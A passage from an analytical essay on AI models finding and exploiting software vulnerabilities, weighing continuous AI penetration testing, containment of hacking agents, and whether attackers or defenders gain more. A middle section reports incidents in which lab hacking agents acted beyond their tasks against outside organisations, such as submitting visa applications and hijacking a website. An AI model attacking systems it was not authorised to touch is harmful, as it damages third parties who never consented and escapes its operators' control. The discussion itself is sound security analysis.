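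| Method, using Claude Mythos 5 | Bugs found without the rule | Bugs found with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| An agent reviews the code | 11 | 20 |
| The model argues informally that the code is correct, looking for gaps | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution (a tool works out which inputs lead to which behavior) | 0 | 13 |
| Fuzzing with the model's help | 0 | 1 |

The two simplest methods did best by a wide margin. Even the 13 in the third row overstates the symbolic engine's contribution, since the model spotted those bugs while reading the code and the engine confirmed only two. Using a better model helped much more than adding machinery. With plain code review and no rule supplied, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug and Mythos 5.2 found 15. Antipov (2026), in *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы*, notes that newer models remember some of the old bugs, which inflates their scores. Memory can't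 explain all of the improvement, because the same project also found previously unknown flaws in macOS and Linux. In the benchmark on *I've done some things*, likewise, no model did better in a full-featured agent than in a basic harness, and a couple did worse.

But Herbert-Voss's scaffolding, unlike a symbolic engine, runs several models and has experts tune them. Anthropic's study tested neither the use of several models nor expert tuning. Tuning might help, since telling Mythos 5 the rule nearly doubled the number of bugs it found by code review (right-hand column). An expert who knows that clients must never see each other's tax returns can put that rule into the scaffolding once and check every page of the website against it.

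Scaffolding also helps with the size of real software. Cloudflare estimated that a single agent session could usefully cover perhaps a tenth of a percent of a 100,000-line codebase. Its harness runs about fifty agents at once, each on a narrow question, and has a separate agent try to disprove every finding. Each agent's task is still simple. Google's experience supports using several methods side by side. Groß (2026), in *Fuzzers vs. AI*, found that over six months Google's AI system reported 45 vulnerabilities in part of the Chrome browser and its traditional fuzzer reported 37, with only a 25% overlap.

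### Which part of the claim holds?

Herbert-Voss was right in April 2026 about recognizing bugs in code that someone has already singled out, although many of the models couldn't tell when a bug had been fixed. There wasn't yet enough evidence for the claim about finding bugs in a whole codebase, but the evidence is much stronger now. Open-weight models have found new vulnerabilities in real software and matched Mythos on one common kind of flaw. Nobody has shown that they match it on subtle bugs in operating systems and browsers, or directly tested Herbert-Voss's exact proposal of several open-weight models working together.

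Herbert-Voss's claim was about finding bugs, and it doesn't follow that restriction is pointless, because Mythos is ahead of other models at building exploits. Epoch AI combined about 15 hacking benchmarks, most of which measure exploit building, and put Mythos seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. On one set of 41 browser flaws, Mythos reached the most serious level of exploit on at least 16, and GPT-5.5 on one or two. AISLE's cheap models described how an attack might work, but nobody had them build one, and Fort accepts that exploit building is what set Mythos apart.

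If the trend held, the leading developers in general would have caught up with Mythos around November 2026, and open-weight models some time later. Restriction therefore probably gave defenders months in which few attackers could turn a new flaw into a difficult exploit. Defenders can gain more time whenever a developer holds back a stronger model. In October, Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) described five complete attack chains against software including Chrome, Safari and Linux, all built with an unreleased internal model. Such delays don't help a company that has left a familiar flaw unfixed, since an attacker can often use an existing exploit.

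## Should defenders attack their own systems with AI first?

Herbert-Voss wants defenders to attack their own systems constantly with AI agents, to find each flaw before a criminal does. The advice doesn't depend on whether Anthropic restricts Mythos, because a criminal with a weaker model can still find an unguarded password reset.

### The case for testing every version

The argument starts from the claim that attacks can now run continuously. A criminal using AI agents can attack the accountants' website on Tuesday and again on Wednesday, after the web developer has changed the login page. A penetration test covers only the website as it was during the test. Goldman reports RunSybil's complaint that companies are rebuilding everything from procurement to engineering around AI but often still treat security testing as "a discrete, scheduled event".

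Suppose the accountants release a new version of their website every week and hire testers once a year. Then 51 of 52 versions go live untested, and a flaw introduced at a random time goes six months on average before the next test. Testing every version by hand, at $30,000 per test, would cost $1.56 million a year. Each test would also take two weeks, so the website would have changed before the report arrived. There also aren't enough testers for every company to do this. Ionescu told Goldman that Sybil supplies a "skill set that is notoriously difficult to find".

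According to TBPN Digest, Herbert-Voss also thinks hacking won't get harder even if AI writes more secure code, because the speed of attack and deployment will be decisive. Faster deployment can outweigh the improvement in security. If AI halves the chance that a new version contains a serious flaw, but a company releases ten times as many versions, it introduces five times as many flaws.

The point about outdated tests is the strongest part of the argument, and it applied to human attackers long before AI. People who don't sell hacking agents have reached similar conclusions. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Sethi quotes cURL's Daniel Stenberg warning that projects without AI code analyzers leave attackers "time and opportunity" to find flaws the projects miss. In *The evolving role of the red team*, Fabian (2026) expects agents to carry out attacks for criminals and governments,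 and sees an opportunity for red teams like the ones he heads at Google.

Testers are scarce, but so are developers who can fix a security flaw without breaking the product, and more testing gives those developers more work.

### How RunSybil tests a live system

In RunSybil's system, one agent directs more specialized ones. The agents explore a running application from the outside, without reading its source code. They look for weaknesses they can combine and test how the application checks who a user is and what that user may see. When they suspect a vulnerability, they try to exploit it and document the result. Goldman contrasts this with Claude Code Security, an Anthropic tool that analyzes source code before a company deploys it.

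Such an agent could log in to the accountants' website as one test client and request a document belonging to another. If it receives the document, the flaw is real, and nobody has to infer that from the code.

Herbert-Voss compares analyzing code to studying dinosaur bones, which reveal an animal's structure but not its muscles, feathers or behavior. TBPN Digest adds that most scanners miss authentication bugs (flaws in how a system checks who someone is), while RunSybil has repeatedly found decade-old ones. This is plausible because whether a password reset is safe can depend on several systems and their settings, and code that looks fine on its own can be unsafe on a badly configured server.

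Code analysis is more useful than this comparison suggests, though. Mozilla says Mythos matches the best human researchers, who find bugs in Firefox largely by reasoning through its source code. An agent working from the outside sees only what it can reach, so it could miss a flaw in a page that only the senior partners can open. A company that can afford both methods should use both. The accountants may have to rely on testing from the outside, because they probably don't have the source code for most of the software they use.

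On the Cloud Security Podcast by Google (2025), the hosts asked Herbert-Voss whether RunSybil's product was "just a fancy LLM stringing together known attacks". Its GraphQL discovery suggests it can do more, but customers could benefit even if it couldn't. An agent that reliably tried well-known attacks on every new version of a customer's software would catch the accountants' password reset flaw.

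The hosts also pointed out that penetration test reports are known for going unread, and asked how a security chief should decide which of a thousand flaws rated critical to fix first. Trying each exploit helps, because a flaw that an agent has already used to reach the tax returns should go to the top of the list. It is riskier to give a flaw low priority because an agent failed to exploit it, since next year's agent may succeed.

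### Letting a hacking agent loose

The podcast's hosts called unleashing a "hacker AI" on systems in everyday use "terrifying", and asked how RunSybil could guarantee that it wouldn't wipe a critical server or knock it offline while exploring. An agent can prove that a flaw lets it delete the accountants' files by deleting them, so a careless test could cause the damage it was meant to prevent.

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* supports offensive AI but recommends keeping it away from live systems. Organizations would build faithful replicas, cut them off from the public internet, limit the agent's tools and keep tamper-evident logs of everything it does. This protects customers, but a replica can differ from the real system in details that matter, such as a forgotten account or a recently changed setting. Finding such details is a major reason to test live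 systems. A company could let agents look for a way into the live system but test anything destructive only on the replica.

A hacking agent can also harm outsiders. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, has a category of 20 posts on cases in which a model accidentally attacked another organization while an AI lab was testing its hacking ability. One post quotes a New York Times report that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the US State Department's website. Willison also cites a Reuters report that OpenAI agents hijacked a German website. AI labs were responsible for these incidents, and none was a customer's penetration test. Still, an agent testing the accountants' website could follow a link to their payroll provider, which never agreed to be a target.

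Herbert-Voss mainly discusses people who misuse AI. In the keynote, Herbert-Voss disputed predictions of fully autonomous cyberattacks, meaning attacks that AI carries out without human help, though a person may still have ordered them. Neither the keynote summaries nor the interviews with Goldman and TBPN show Herbert-Voss discussing agents that attack outsiders without being told to.

The difference affects who is at risk. A thief who wants money leaves the accountants alone if robbing them costs more than it brings in. An agent that has misunderstood its task doesn't weigh this, so having little worth stealing doesn't protect them. Repairing the password reset protects them in both cases. But if thousands of companies take Herbert-Voss's advice, many more hacking agents will be running, and some may misunderstand their tasks, which is a risk to weigh against the benefits of early adoption.

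### Who gains more?

Adkins, Evron and Schneier (2025), in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, argue that attackers have long had the advantage and that AI threatens to tip the balance completely in their favor. An AI agent can help an attacker even if it excels in just one of speed, scale, scope or sophistication. They think defenders can no longer assume that they have time to install a fix after a flaw becomes known, or that attackers can't exploit a flaw whose details are secret.

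Adkins and colleagues also sketch how defense might catch up, though they call all of it speculation. Companies could make vulnerability research a routine operation, which the sketchterms "VulnOps". Herbert-Voss recommends something similar. Later, software makers might find and repair flaws automatically before release. Eventually an organization's agents might repair other companies' products without waiting for the vendor, although it isn't clear who would be liable if such a repair broke something.

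*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks* cites Potter et al. (2025) and Carlini et al. (2025) as suggesting that AI agents will benefit attackers more than defenders. It describes the attacker much as Carlini et al. do, as a technically skilled criminal who wants money and is limited mainly by a shortage of labor, which AI makes cheap.

AI can also make a successful attack worth more. Ransomware gangs have mostly treated victims alike because studying each one took too long. An agent can read everything on the accountants' server and pick out the client who would pay most to keep a tax return private. In the earlier inequality, p × G > c, the gain G rises and the cost c falls. Defenders seem unlikely to benefit as much from reading their own files.

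Despite this, the paper concludes that defenders must build offensive agents. The two positions are compatible because the accountants can't control whether criminals have AI. If criminals do have it, the accountants are better off with a tool that finds some of the flaws in their own systems than without one, even if AI helps the criminals more. The paper also argues that the tool should be offensive because existing methods of detecting vulnerabilities are poor at predicting how attacks will happen.

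The argument would fail if building hacking agents for defenders made attackers much stronger. Ionescu told Goldman that RunSybil built Sybil with the experience of the industry's best red teamers, and that "everyone who runs Sybil has that power". That power is a good reason for defenders to buy Sybil, but also to be careful about who else can buy it. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks* proposes releasing stronger agents in stages and confining them to the replicas. Their findings would be used to train separate agents that can only detect and repair flaws, which developers could safely give to everyone.

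Mozilla is more optimistic than any of these writers. In the Firefox announcement that LWN quotes, it argues that attackers benefit when humans can find bugs that machines can't, because an attacker can spend months of expensive human effort on a single bug while the defender has to guard against all of them. If machines can find every bug cheaply, the defender can find them all. Mozilla had seen no bug from Mythos that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, and it expects this to continue because people design software like Firefox to be understandable. The argument holds only if somebody fixes the bugs faster than developers write new ones.

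### Finding flaws faster than anyone can fix them

Firefox is the most encouraging case. According to a reader's comment on LWN, Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities that Mozilla fixed in version 148. Two versions later, Mozilla shipped fixes for the 271 that Mythos found, a twelvefold increase. Another reader asked how many false reports Mozilla's staff had to discard. Mozilla didn't give the number in its announcement, but its staff were able to handle the workload.

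Few organizations are in the position of Mozilla, which controls its own code, employs people who know that code well, and can send updates straight to users' browsers. Only about one in eight of the flaws that Anthropic reported to open-source projects had a fix by November.

Suppose a company's software has 40 serious flaws, and an AI tool reveals all of them to the company four weeks before attackers get the same tool. Suppose also that attackers working by hand have a 1% chance of exploiting each flaw, and that AI raises this to 10%. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one break-in is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, where q is the chance that attackers exploit each flaw and n is the number of flaws still unfixed.

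| Flaws fixed per week | Flaws left after four weeks | Chance of a break-in, attackers working by hand | Chance of a break-in, attackers using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 33% | 99% |
| 2 | 32 | 28% | 97% |
| 5 | 20 | 18% | 88% |
| 9 | 4 | 4% | 34% |
| 10 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Before anyone had the tool, each company faced a 33% risk. Once both sides have it, the company that fixes ten flaws a week is safe, while the one that fixes two a week faces a 97% risk despite its head start. Fixing half the flaws lowers the risk only to 88%, because an attacker needs just one of the remaining flaws.

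Real companies never reach zero flaws, since tools miss some and new code adds others. Flaws also differ in importance. If only five of the 40 lead an attacker to anything valuable, a company that fixes only two a week can fix those five in less than three weeks, provided it knows which they are. The best argument for a tool that tries its exploits, instead of only listing suspected flaws, is that it helps identify the ones that matter.

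Slow defenders can also be harmed when someone else moves quickly. In October 2026, researchers using GPT-5.6 Sol found a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. An attacker could exploit it to take over the computer running any site with an unpatched version. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *The Hackening* that the plan was to distribute the fix before announcing the flaw, but the fix came out more than six hours early. Dan Lorenc, who had decided to ship it, explained that one of the original researchers had told Lorenc's team that something was coming in PHP. The team found the same flaw independently that night.

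If a hint is enough for a capable team to find a flaw overnight, a published fix gives attackers even more to work with, because they can compare the old code with the new. PHP's maintainers protected everyone who updated quickly, but anyone who didn't was probably in more danger than before the researchers found the flaw.

### Layers, and who will pay for them

The keynote named four advances that defenders should embrace, according to daily.dev. Better reasoning helps a model identify when two minor flaws are dangerous together. Better tool calling lets it send requests to a website and act on the replies. Harness engineering and multi-agent systems both improve the scaffolding around the model. Attackers can also use all four advances.

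Herbert-Voss's other recommendation, to build several layers of defense, helps defenders much more than attackers. The accountants could require a second login check, keep old tax returns on a separate server, and set an alarm for unusually large downloads. Suppose such layers cut the chance of exploiting each flaw from 10% back to 1%. The company that fixes two flaws a week would then face a 28% risk, lower than the risk to the company that fixes nine a week without the extra layers.

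Layers also help against break-ins that start with a stolen password or a known vulnerability, which are still the most common kind, according to TrustedSec's *Mythos Memory Loss and the Part InfoSec Keeps Missing*. An agent that tests the website every night won't stop an accountant from typing a password into a fake login page. The experts in Johnson's *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (2026) think familiar security practices can largely control the danger. Herbert-Voss agrees that many of these practices are long overdue, which raises the question of why companies would adopt them now.

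Herbert-Voss's answer is partly economic. DigitalToday reports a prediction that security teams will take up AI, and defend better as a result, under financial pressures such as the need to "secure GPU and data centre costs". This probably means that companies have spent so much on chips and data centers that they must find paying uses for them, and security is one. That pressure could well make defensive tools cheaper. But it could also make attackers' tools cheaper, since attackers buy computing power too, and it doesn't pay for developers to fix the flaws the tools find.

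Herbert-Voss is less hopeful about small customers. According to TBPN Digest's summary of the interview, people don't pay for security voluntarily, and a ten-person startup that pays $20 to $200 a month for an AI tool will balk at paying extra to secure what it builds. RunSybil is therefore concentrating on large enterprises with decades-old code and legal obligations. Some of these companies want it to replace their bug bounties entirely, but their security teams worry that the product will displace them, so RunSybil sends engineers to work alongside customers and win their trust.

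A firm of sixty accountants is unlikely to be on its list. The firm will benefit from early adoption mainly if its software vendors test their products this way and fix what they find, and if someone at the firm installs the updates.
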